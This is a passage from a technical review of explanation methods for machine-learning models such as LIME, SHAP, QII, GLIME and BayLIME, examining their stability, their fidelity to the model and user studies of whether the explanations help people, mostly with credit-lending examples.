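| LightGBM | 0.636 | 0.930 |

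Across all three datasets, LIME's scores ranged from 0.524 to 0.829 and were below SHAP's for every model. LIME's scores reflect both its response to noise in the case and variation from the random seed, because the procedure has no step that keeps its random samples fixed. SHAP had no variation from the seed because the software computed exact values from the structure of the trees. Running LIME again on the unchanged cases would have shown how much of the difference came from sampling.

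The same study gives some evidence that instability can come from the model. For random forests, the rank correlation between the stability of the SHAP values and the stability of the predictions was 0.72. For the three kinds of boosted trees, it was between 0.33 and 0.44, so explanations often changed when the predictions hardly did.

Training data mattered too. Văduva and colleagues retrained LightGBM on employee turnover data after adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.864 to 0.874, but the SHAP score fell from 0.936 to 0.700. These SHAP values contain no sampling noise, so the fall cannot be due to the seed. A lender that has tested stability should test it again after retraining its model.

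### Do tiny weights cause the instability?

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights its samples. Tan and colleagues argue instead that the weights are the main cause of LIME's instability.

Their argument starts with an image divided into 20 patches. A typical sample greys out ten of them. If k patches are grey, the sample's Euclidean distance from the original is √k, and their formula gives it a weight of exp(−k/σ²). At a kernel width σ of 0.25, a sample with ten grey patches has a weight of exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one grey patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and just two samples in 100,000 have one grey patch or none.

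The weighted errors of all the altered images then sum to almost zero, while the ridge penalty keeps its full strength of 1. The regression therefore minimizes its total loss by setting the coefficients close to zero, regardless of what the model outputs.

The tiny differences that remain depend on the seed. In this formula, each additional grey patch divides a sample's weight by about nine million, so among 1,000 random samples, the few with the fewest grey patches, typically three, outweigh all the others combined. The ranking therefore depends mostly on which patches are grey in those few images.

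This explanation is correct for the Euclidean distance. However, Garreau and Mardaoui give the cosine distance as the package's default, with the same width of 0.25. An image with half of its patches grey then lies at a distance of 1 − √0.5 = 0.29, compared with √10 = 3.16 by the Euclidean measure. With the default formula its weight is

exp(−0.29² / (2 · 0.25²)) ≈ 0.50

Tan and colleagues' experiments did not use this default. Their appendix says that they set the distance to Euclidean, following the 2016 paper's recommendation for images. They thus combined the paper's distance with a width that the package pairs with the cosine distance. (The package also has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, which changes the 10⁻⁷⁰ to about 10⁻³⁵. That is still far too small to matter.)

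With the default distance, the penalty hardly affects the result. A thousand samples with weights of about 0.50 have a total weight of about 500. Each patch is grey half of the time, so its weighted spread is about 500 · 1/4 = 125. The penalty is only 1, so it shrinks the coefficients by less than 1 per cent. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples and the usual penalty, and the results were close to the values they had calculated without a penalty.

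Weighting the samples reduces the information they provide. The effective number of samples, commonly calculated from their weights w as (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. At the default settings, 1,000 samples give an effective number of about 990 for a table with ten inputs, 960 for an image with 72 patches and 660 for a long text. With the Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, an image run has only a few effective samples, however many are drawn.

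So the reason in the 2016 claim is wrong. Weighting can only lower the effective number of samples, and default LIME is fairly repeatable for tables and images because its weights are nearly equal. Tan and colleagues' diagnosis applies to narrow kernels, including those so narrow that coefficients for tables vanish, but not to the package's default for images.

Even with narrow kernels, the penalty causes only part of the instability. When Tan and colleagues removed it, stability improved only a little, whereas removing the weights helped much more. Without a penalty, a regression that relies on a few samples still has too little information to determine dozens of coefficients.

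Sampling noise makes explanations vary even when the weights cause no problems. If the model's outputs scatter around the surrogate with a standard deviation of 0.1, a patch's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.006 with 1,000 equally weighted samples. Patches whose true coefficients differ by less than that will often swap ranks between runs.

### More samples or better samples

The most direct repair is to draw more samples. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples, and an analyst doesn't know in advance how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME uses a hypothesis test to decide how many to draw.

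Lasso adds inputs one at a time and always takes the one with the strongest correlation with the errors that remain. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability p that a new set of samples would reverse their order. If p exceeds a chosen limit α, it increases the number of samples from n to

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α and Z_p are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities α and p. For example, if α is 5 per cent and 1,000 samples leave a 25 per cent chance of a reversal, S-LIME needs about 5,900 samples. At a 40 per cent chance, it needs about 42,000.

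S-LIME needs additional runs of the model, and when inputs are tied, no number of runs would settle their order. Income and debts are tied for the refused applicant, so S-LIME would keep drawing samples until it reached a maximum set by the user. Reporting the tie would be more useful. The test also covers only the order in which inputs enter. To save time, Zhou and colleagues compare just the two leading candidates, although they describe a stricter version that compares the leader with all the others.

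Tan and colleagues' GLIME changes how LIME draws the samples. One version, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the coin tosses, using the keep probability given earlier, and weights all samples equally, whereas LIME draws mostly distant images and then gives them tiny weights. Without the penalty, GLIME-Binomial has the same limit as LIME with the Euclidean distance. Tan and colleagues prove that far fewer samples are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. The guarantee is still of little use at a width of σ = 0.25, because the required sample size contains the factor exp(4/σ²), which is about 10²⁸.

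They report the following average overlaps between the top 20 patches. The second column follows from the keep probability:

| Kernel width | Chance that a patch is grey | Overlap, 128 samples | Overlap, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect overlap in the first row is suspect because it probably reflects the order in which the software lists tied patches. With 72 patches and 1,024 samples, the chance that even one patch turns grey in the whole run is less than 1 per cent. Almost every run would therefore query the model only on the original image, which gives no information about any patch.

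The last row better represents LIME at its default settings, because patches are grey almost half the time in both. Its overlap of 0.661 means two lists of 20 patches share about 16.

GLIME is a real improvement between these extremes, where an analyst wants a fairly narrow kernel that still greys out some patches. With the default settings for images and tables, it can increase the number of effective samples by only a few per cent. A variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds a little random noise to the image instead of greying out patches. Its overlap was between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width in the same experiment. But it measures the model's response to slight changes, so it doesn't show what happens when a patch disappears.

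### Real neighbours

DLIME, by Zafar and Khan, removes the random samples. It divides the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the case and fits a linear model to the real cases in it. The same data and case therefore always give the same explanation, but the analyst can no longer choose which combinations of inputs to run through the model. Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation. Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*, add that small datasets lead to poor clusters.

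Their own method, ITL-LIME, borrows cases from a larger dataset with the same inputs and outcomes. A small bank could use applicants from a larger one, for example. The method has these steps:

1. Divide the larger dataset into clusters, each represented by one real case.
2. Choose the cluster whose representative is most similar to the applicant and has the same outcome.
3. Combine its members with the applicant's nearest neighbours in the small bank's own data.
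4. Train a neural network that places similar cases close together, and weight each case by its distance from the applicant in that space.
5. Run the small bank's model on these cases and fit a weighted linear surrogate.

This avoids many implausible applicants, but it requires a suitable second dataset and trains a new network for every explanation. The network learns by comparing each case with randomly altered copies, which brings back some of the randomness that using real neighbours removes. If the two banks' customers differ, the explanation may describe how the model treats people who would never apply to the small bank.

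An older method, ALIME, keeps random samples but measures their distance with a neural network trained on the data. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, its overlap at a width of 0.25 rose from 0.618 with 128 samples to 0.803 with 1,024. At a width of 5, its overlap was slightly lower than GLIME-Binomial's.

### Priors, intervals and tuned widths

BayLIME, as Raza and colleagues describe it, uses Bayesian reasoning to add prior knowledge. The analyst chooses an expected value for each coefficient and how much weight to give it, and BayLIME averages that value with the estimate from the samples. If the prior for income is −0.2 and carries as much weight as the samples, which give −0.4, the explanation reports −0.3. Two runs then differ by half as much as they would without the prior, because the prior contributes the same amount each time. A wrong prior also introduces the same error in every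 run. Ridge regression is a special case in which the prior value is always zero, which is why a dominant penalty pulls LIME's coefficients toward zero.

BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues proposed in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021), uses Bayesian regression mainly to report uncertainty. It gives an interval for each coefficient and estimates how many more samples would narrow the interval to a chosen width. This takes less computation than running LIME dozens of times, and it lets a reader see when two inputs are too close to rank. For the refused applicant, a 95 per cent interval for income would be roughly −0.417 ± 0.014. The interval doesn't account for how the coefficient would change under other settings, such as a different kernel width or set of ranges.

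*OptiLIME* (2020), by Visani, Bagli and Chesani, tunes the kernel width. A wide kernel usually gives more repeatable coefficients, while a narrow one lets the surrogate fit the model more closely near the case. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and adherence. The user sets how closely the surrogate must fit, and OptiLIME searches for the width that gives the most stable explanation at that level.

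Searching for a stable width is better than using an arbitrary default, but it also changes which comparison the coefficient describes. For the second lender in the kernel-width example, the income coefficient changes sign between widths of 0.5 and 1. Choosing a width for stability could therefore reverse the stated effect of income without any change in the applicant or the model. An analyst who tunes the width should report it and show the coefficients at several other widths.

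### Sampling error in Shapley-based QII

QII estimates Shapley values from random orders and random replacement cases, so its results vary with the seed too. For the refused applicant, each draw takes two model runs and contributes −1 to the income estimate with probability 1/8, and 0 otherwise. With 5,000 runs, or 2,500 draws, the estimate of −0.125 has a standard error of 0.0066. LIME's standard error with the same number of runs is almost the same, at 0.0070, but this is less than 2 per cent of its estimate, compared with about 5 per cent for QII.

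QII's advantage is that each estimate is a plain average, so the analyst can calculate its error directly, without accounting for a penalty or the random selection of inputs. LIME, however, uses each model run to estimate all coefficients at once, an advantage that grows with the number of inputs.

QII also avoids the jumps at the edges of ranges, as the linear example showed. It still jumps when a small change in income reverses a yes/no decision, but that jump comes from the model.

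*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a test for unequal treatment on synthetic data. The results of such comparisons depend on how the software computes the Shapley values. Exact algorithms for trees have no sampling error, but KernelSHAP and QII usually do, so switching from LIME to a sampled Shapley method doesn't in itself make an explanation repeatable.

### Repeatable but wrong

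The easiest way to make LIME perfectly repeatable is to fix its random seed. Every run then draws the same samples and returns the same coefficients, with the same sampling error. A fixed seed is useful for records because others can reproduce the calculation, but it hides the variation between runs that would alert readers to that error.

All the stability measures can give perfect scores to wrong explanations. A program that attributed every refusal to income, always with a coefficient of −1, would score perfectly on Jaccard overlap, both of Visani and colleagues' indices and the Lipschitz estimate. But it would be wrong about an applicant with a high income who was refused because of high debts.

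When inputs overlap, DLIME has the same weakness as the regression on real applicants in the premium-card example. It could wrongly attribute the result to the missing card every time, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

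## Whether the explanations match the model

To test an explanation's fidelity, researchers can explain a model when they already know which inputs it uses, measure how far the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's near the case being explained, or delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and record how the model's output changes. None of these tests is conclusive by itself.

### Models whose inputs are known

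In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and small decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. Each model used at most ten words of any review, so the words a correct explanation should list were known. LIME listed ten words per review and on average found more than 90 per cent of the words the model used. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing one word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

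This score, called recall, does not fall when LIME lists words the model did not use. If a model used four words of a review, a list of ten that included those four would score 100 per cent. Recall also does not measure whether the coefficients have the right signs and sizes. The test therefore shows that LIME finds the relevant words in simple models, which is a minimum requirement.

A second experiment simulated users who had to decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed from the review. The simulated user removed the same words from LIME's surrogate and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed. Simulated users judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with three other explanation methods, on both sets of reviews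 and for all four types of model tested.

The rules for when users trusted a prediction favoured LIME over the greedy method and a random choice of words. Users of those two methods distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. Ten random words include at least one such word about 94 per cent of the time, so users shown random words distrusted almost every prediction. The comparison with the third competitor, which takes gradients of a smooth approximation to the whole model, is fairer because its users followed the same rule as LIME's.

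The last simulation tested how well explanations help a user choose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words that helped to predict the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The forests in each pair had almost the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user marked every artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest that relied on them less. The user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method, especially when SP-LIME selected the reviews. However, the simulated user recognized every artificial word, which is easier than spotting a misleading word in real data.

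Amoukou and Brunel set a harder test in 2026. Their simplest model has six independent inputs, spread evenly between −1 and 1. It returns X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ is positive. For each case they took a method's two highest-ranked inputs, leaving out X₆, and checked whether the formula that applied to the case used them. Two further models added squares, roots and products. These are the shares of correct inputs over 50 runs:

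| Model | LIME | Local Shapley values | LOCO (one ranking for all cases) | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 53% | 41% | 50% | 97% |
| Squares and roots | 43% | 30% | 50% | 86% |
| Products | 44% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

LIME did no better overall than LOCO, which gives every case the same explanation. LIME's default settings for tabular data would largely explain this. With six inputs, each divided into four ranges, and the kernel width given in the package's documentation, only 52 per cent of the weighted samples have X₆ on the same side of zero as the case. The two formulas therefore contribute almost equally to the regression, and an input in the right formula gets a coefficient only about 8 per cent larger than an equally unusual input in the wrong one.

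The 41 per cent for Shapley values is harder to explain. In the simplest model, the exact Shapley value of an input is three quarters of the input's value if the formula that applies uses it, and one quarter if only the other formula uses it. Ranking the inputs by these exact values would get about 80 per cent right. Some detail of the estimation or scoring probably lowered the result, so the experiment seems to overstate how often Shapley values are misleading.

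Leaving X₆ out of the scoring is also debatable, because X₆ decides which formula applies and many readers would want to see it in the explanation. Amoukou and Brunel, who developed R-LOCO, describe a model on which it can fail. If the output is X₂ multiplied by the sign of X₁, R-LOCO's usual measure of importance cannot distinguish cases with a positive X₁ from those with a negative one.

### The surrogate's error near the case

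The correct explanation is rarely known for a real model, so most studies measure how well the surrogate imitates the model. LIME's software does this with R², calculated on the same perturbed samples it used to fit the surrogate. Because those samples mostly lie far from the case being explained, a high R² is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the model near that case.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding up the effects of ten inputs, but gives a score of 0 to anyone who matches a known fraud pattern on at least nine of them. When LIME explains the score of an applicant who fits the pattern exactly, only about 3 in 100,000 of its samples stay in the applicant's range on nine or more inputs, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to samples that the fraud rule does not affect. R² would be close to 1, but the surrogate would be wrong about this applicant and similar ones.

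A better test draws new samples close to the case, but the result still depends on how fit is measured. R² compares the error with the variation in the model's outputs, so it can be low where the model is nearly flat, even if the errors are tiny. The root mean squared error (RMSE) avoids this problem, but where the model is flat, even a surrogate that always returns the same number can have a low RMSE.

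Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, used RMSE to test their method, HF-LIME. It draws all its samples from a ball around the case and fits a surrogate made of hinge functions, straight lines that can bend at chosen points. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that draws samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate. The tests covered five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, with 50,000 new samples per case. These are the average errors on their credit data, which have 15 inputs:

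| Model | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 1 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | 2.9 (default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 1 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Neural network | 2.9 (default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

Across all the tests, HF-LIME's error was 65 per cent lower than LIME's on average, and LEMON's was 47 per cent lower. So most of the improvement came from sampling near the case, which doesn't require a more complex surrogate. The hinges helped much more with the random forest than with the neural network. Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout, but their results include a few exceptions. For example, for a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, LEMON's error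 was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

LIME's error of 0.650 for the neural network is remarkably high, since a surrogate that always answered 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The test may be part of the reason. At the default width, the test samples vary around the case with a standard deviation of 2.9 for each input. If the inputs are standardized, many of these samples lie far outside the data from which LIME draws its own samples. Shrestha and colleagues say that this width is too large to count as local.

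A surrogate can also fit well and still produce a misleading attribution. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges that involve an input. Suppose the score rises by 2 for each unit of an input, and the surrogate's hinges meet at 5. The surrogate can represent this straight line as 2 times the amount above 5, minus 2 times the amount below 5. If HF-LIME adds the coefficients, the input gets an attribution of 2 − 2 = 0, although the surrogate reproduces its effect perfectly.

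*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the linear surrogate with a neural tree, a decision tree whose sharp thresholds are made gradual and then adjusted to fit the model more closely. The paper explains a neural network on eight datasets and measures R² on perturbed samples. The average R² was 0.51 for linear surrogates, 0.60 for ordinary trees and 0.75 for neural trees. The largest gain over the linear surrogate was on Californian house prices, from 0.297 to 0.960, but an ordinary tree reached 0.890 there. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate was best, at 0.865 compared with 0.713 for the neural tree. On several datasets, explanations from neural trees also varied more between runs.

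*ABLE* keeps the surrogate simple and changes the samples. It starts from 150 points close to the case. For each point, it searches for a small change that reverses the model's decision, then for another that restores it. It fits a logistic regression to the resulting 300 points, which lie close to the model's decision boundary on both sides. The surrogate therefore describes what separates approval from refusal at the nearest part of the boundary, even if the applicant is not close to it.

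On six datasets with three neural networks each, the best version of this method averaged an R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. For one network that predicted credit card default, the scores were 0.983 and 0.412. Three of the four versions need the model's gradients, and the fourth, which works with black-box access, averaged 0.831.

These scores are not directly comparable, because each method's test samples came from its own sampling procedure. The new surrogate had to fit only a small region around the case, while LIME's had to fit a much wider one, which is harder for any simple model. The researchers also chose the size of the region by comparing R² on the same six datasets. Testing both surrogates on the same nearby points, as in the HF-LIME study, would have been fairer.

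In all these studies, the researchers tested a method they had developed themselves. Results from another team can be less favourable. For example, Shrestha and colleagues describe GLIME's sampling as a way to improve fidelity, but in the tests for *ABLE*, GLIME's average R² was 0.502, the same as LIME's. The evidence that sampling closer to the case improves the fit there is fairly strong, because it comes from several teams and is what one would expect. The exact size of each gain is much less certain.

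### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is right, the output should change more than it would after replacing low-ranked inputs. The test works for any attribution, including Shapley values, which don't come with a surrogate meant to imitate the model near the case.

The test's result depends on what replaces the deleted values. Amoukou and Brunel set them to zero, which can create an impossible case for an input such as age. They applied the test to boosted-tree models on two datasets and measured how much predictive performance fell. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO identified important inputs better than every other method. On the Californian house-price data, it was best for the top three inputs, but a competing method was slightly better after that. R-LOCO defines importance as the loss of predictive performance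 when an input is missing, so this test measures almost exactly what the method was built to find.

Deletion tests can also make a correct explanation look wrong. For the applicant who has a low income and high debts, an analyst who replaced only the top-ranked input would see no change and conclude that the input was irrelevant.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, mention a variant called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the top-ranked inputs. They point out that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. The variant also tests a new model instead of the one being explained. In the premium-card example, a model retrained without income and debts would use the card and make the same decisions. Income and debts would then look unimportant, although the original model used nothing else.

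### How often explanation methods disagree

When the correct explanation is unknown, many analysts run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Almost all said that the numbers were not comparable between methods. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

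From these answers, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. Four compare the top k inputs of two explanations:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of inputs that appear on both lists.
- **Rank agreement:** the share that appear on both lists in the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** the share that appear on both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** the share with the same position and the same sign.

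Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how two explanations order the inputs a user selects. Rank correlation compares the whole order, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of input pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

They applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using two tabular datasets, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Feature agreement was higher, but this means little because each list contained five of the seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, and random lists would share 71 per cent of their entries on average.

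The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The researchers used large numbers of samples, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the disagreement.

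They also showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people (the paper's introduction says 24), about half of them from universities. In 68 per cent of their answers, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers had chosen pairs with different levels of agreement. More worryingly, in 86 per cent of responses about how they dealt with disagreement, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

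### Error or different questions?

Two correct explanations can differ because they are based on different comparisons. This is why income had opposite signs under LIME and the Shapley value for the applicant who earns 31,000.

The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this explanation. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes with an input. The second also accounts for the input's size or its distance from a reference, so an input with a steep slope can still contribute little if its value is close to the reference.

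Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable for someone who has not yet decided what to ask, but an applicant or auditor often has a definite question, which at least one of the conflicting explanations may not answer. One of the data scientists interviewed described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. To find out how the bankruptcy affected this application with everything else unchanged, the analyst can remove it and run the model again.

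*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how explanations change when a model receives age in a few broad groups instead of as an exact number. The more this changed the model's output, the more SHAP's value for age tended to change, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was only about 0.10. One possible reason is that LIME's coefficients measure slopes, so its constant term can absorb a general rise or fall in the output. Another is that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's for the same case, which could have hidden a real effect. The paper does not establish which reason is correct.

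An analyst can separate the two causes by giving each method the same reference cases, the same replacement values and enough samples. If KernelSHAP's results still differ from QII's estimates from random feature orders, that suggests an error, but LIME's results may differ because it weights samples differently.

Some researchers have tried to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models with agreement between the methods as one of the goals. This could spare users from contradictory reports, but it produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain one that a lender already uses. A 2024 method, which Amoukou and Brunel include in their comparisons, searches for regions of the data where several explanation methods agree.

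Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they match the model. Methods that replace inputs in the same unrealistic way can make the same mistake, and taking the majority result from similar methods doesn't correct it. A model's owner can also make such explanations misleading, so an outside auditor cannot rely on them alone.

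## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can match the model without helping the person who reads it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people find a flawed model, predict what a model will do, make better decisions with its advice, or judge how much to trust it. The evidence that they help is strongest for finding flaws, mainly ones that are easy to recognize. None of the experiments below tested QII. Several used SHAP, whose charts look much like a report of QII's Shapley values, so their results probably apply to how people read such a report.

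### Finding a flawed model

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with real people in addition to their tests with simulated users. In one, crowd workers chose between two classifiers that labelled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. The original classifier relied partly on message headers, and the second was trained on the same posts with many of the misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6). The second was more accurate on 1,638 web pages collected separately (69.0 per cent against 57.3), so anyone who chose by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on new data.

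The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six documents, with six-word explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method that removes one word at a time, and the documents were either random or chosen by submodular pick. Each of the four groups had 100 people, and all were good at identifying the better classifier. LIME's explanations led to more correct choices than the greedy method's, and submodular pick led to more than random selection did.

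In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten documents with ten-word explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without each person's words, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, and repeated the process once, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and the three rounds took less than 11 minutes of work in total. With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, at least two thirds of the words they saw, since the explanations could show at most 300 different words. A comparison with a program that deleted the same number of listed words at random would have shown how much the workers' judgement contributed.

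The last experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again:

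| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint. The experiment with two text classifiers also had no group that saw only the documents. Ribeiro and colleagues partly answer this objection by citing an earlier study in which people examined many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still missed the serious problems in the data. But those people had a different task, so the comparison is loose.

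The researchers also knew the flaws in advance, and a layperson could recognize them, because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. A flaw in a credit model is often harder to spot, because length of residence looks like a sensible reason to refuse credit even if the model uses it as a proxy for a protected trait.

Professionals did worse with less obvious flaws. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model trained on census income data with several problems, most of them planted. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and can be read directly. The participants answered questions about the inputs concerned, and these are the numbers who identified each problem with the data:

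| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data date from 1994 and may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| Some missing ages were replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns record education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

The researchers asked directly whether the model would work on current data, which makes the high score in the first row less impressive. In a later survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants also tended to favor deploying the model despite signs of problems, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

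The study with 11 participants cannot show whether they would have found more problems without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. People who used static charts, from SHAP or a generalized additive model, spent about a fifth as much time on the task as a group without explanation tools, and their answers about the data and the model were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more mental effort.

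Kaur and her co-authors think people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Their example is a first-class passenger on the Titanic whom a model predicts to survive. Someone looking for a change that would reverse the prediction might raise the passenger's age from 37 to 70, because the charts show that older people were less likely to survive. That answer is plausible but wrong, because travelling first class offsets the effect of age. In the experiment, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism. This is the strongest evidence here that explanation tools can make understanding worse, although the experiment covered only two kinds of chart, and its questions were about the data as well as the model.

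### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared how well LIME and four other methods help people do this. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, using film reviews and census income data.

One of their tests had these steps:

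1. The student studies 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. The student predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. The student studies the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs for the same new cases again.

In the other test, the students saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so guessing the true answer would not help.

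With LIME, accuracy on the census data rose by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). On film reviews it rose by only 1 point (interval about −9 to 11). None of the other four methods produced a clear gain on either kind of data when both tests were combined.

The result for tables is encouraging but uncertain. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, and if no method had any effect, a result at least this strong would still turn up about 13 per cent of the time. Only a few students took each version of the test. The method that combined LIME's explanation with three others raised accuracy on the census data by only 0.33 points, so either the additional material cancelled LIME's benefit or the benefit was partly luck.

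One of the film reviews suggests why LIME helped less with text. The model rated it positive, and LIME gave five of its words weights below 0.04. The altered version replaced three of those words, changing "human events" to "devoid events", for example, and the model rated it negative. No student could have predicted this from the weights, because they show the effect of removing "human" but not of replacing it with "devoid".

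Students gave LIME's explanations average ratings of 5.36 out of 7 for tabular data and 4.78 for text, the highest of any method on both. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict correctly when they rated an explanation highly. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people learned from an explanation.

*Why model why?* (Dieber and Kirrane, 2020) reports a small usability study in which six people, three of whom knew some machine learning, saw LIME's output for a model that predicts rain in Australia. On average, they rated how well they could interpret it at 3.66 out of 10. After a short introduction to the charts, the average rating for a second example was 7.66. The introduction clearly made them feel more at ease, but the study did not test whether they could predict the model's output any better.

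Before the introduction, only one of the six could say why the model had made its prediction. Dieber and Kirrane accepted the answer that the numbers in LIME's chart determine the classification. Strictly speaking, this is wrong too, because those numbers only approximate the model.

All six participants had trouble with the coefficients, which seemed inconsistent with the predictions. In one display, afternoon humidity had a coefficient of 0.31 in favour of rain, while the predicted probability of rain was only 0.21. The two numbers are compatible because other inputs can count against rain and the surrogate has a constant term, but the display did not include this explanation. The fit measure R² was more useful. Four participants, once they knew what it meant, noticed that it was low and doubted the explanation's reliability.

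### Making better decisions

A lender's employee who reviews applications needs to know when to follow the model and when to overrule it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing the advice of an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, through a dashboard or a chat. These are the averages for four of the five groups:

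| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat run by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first decision | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
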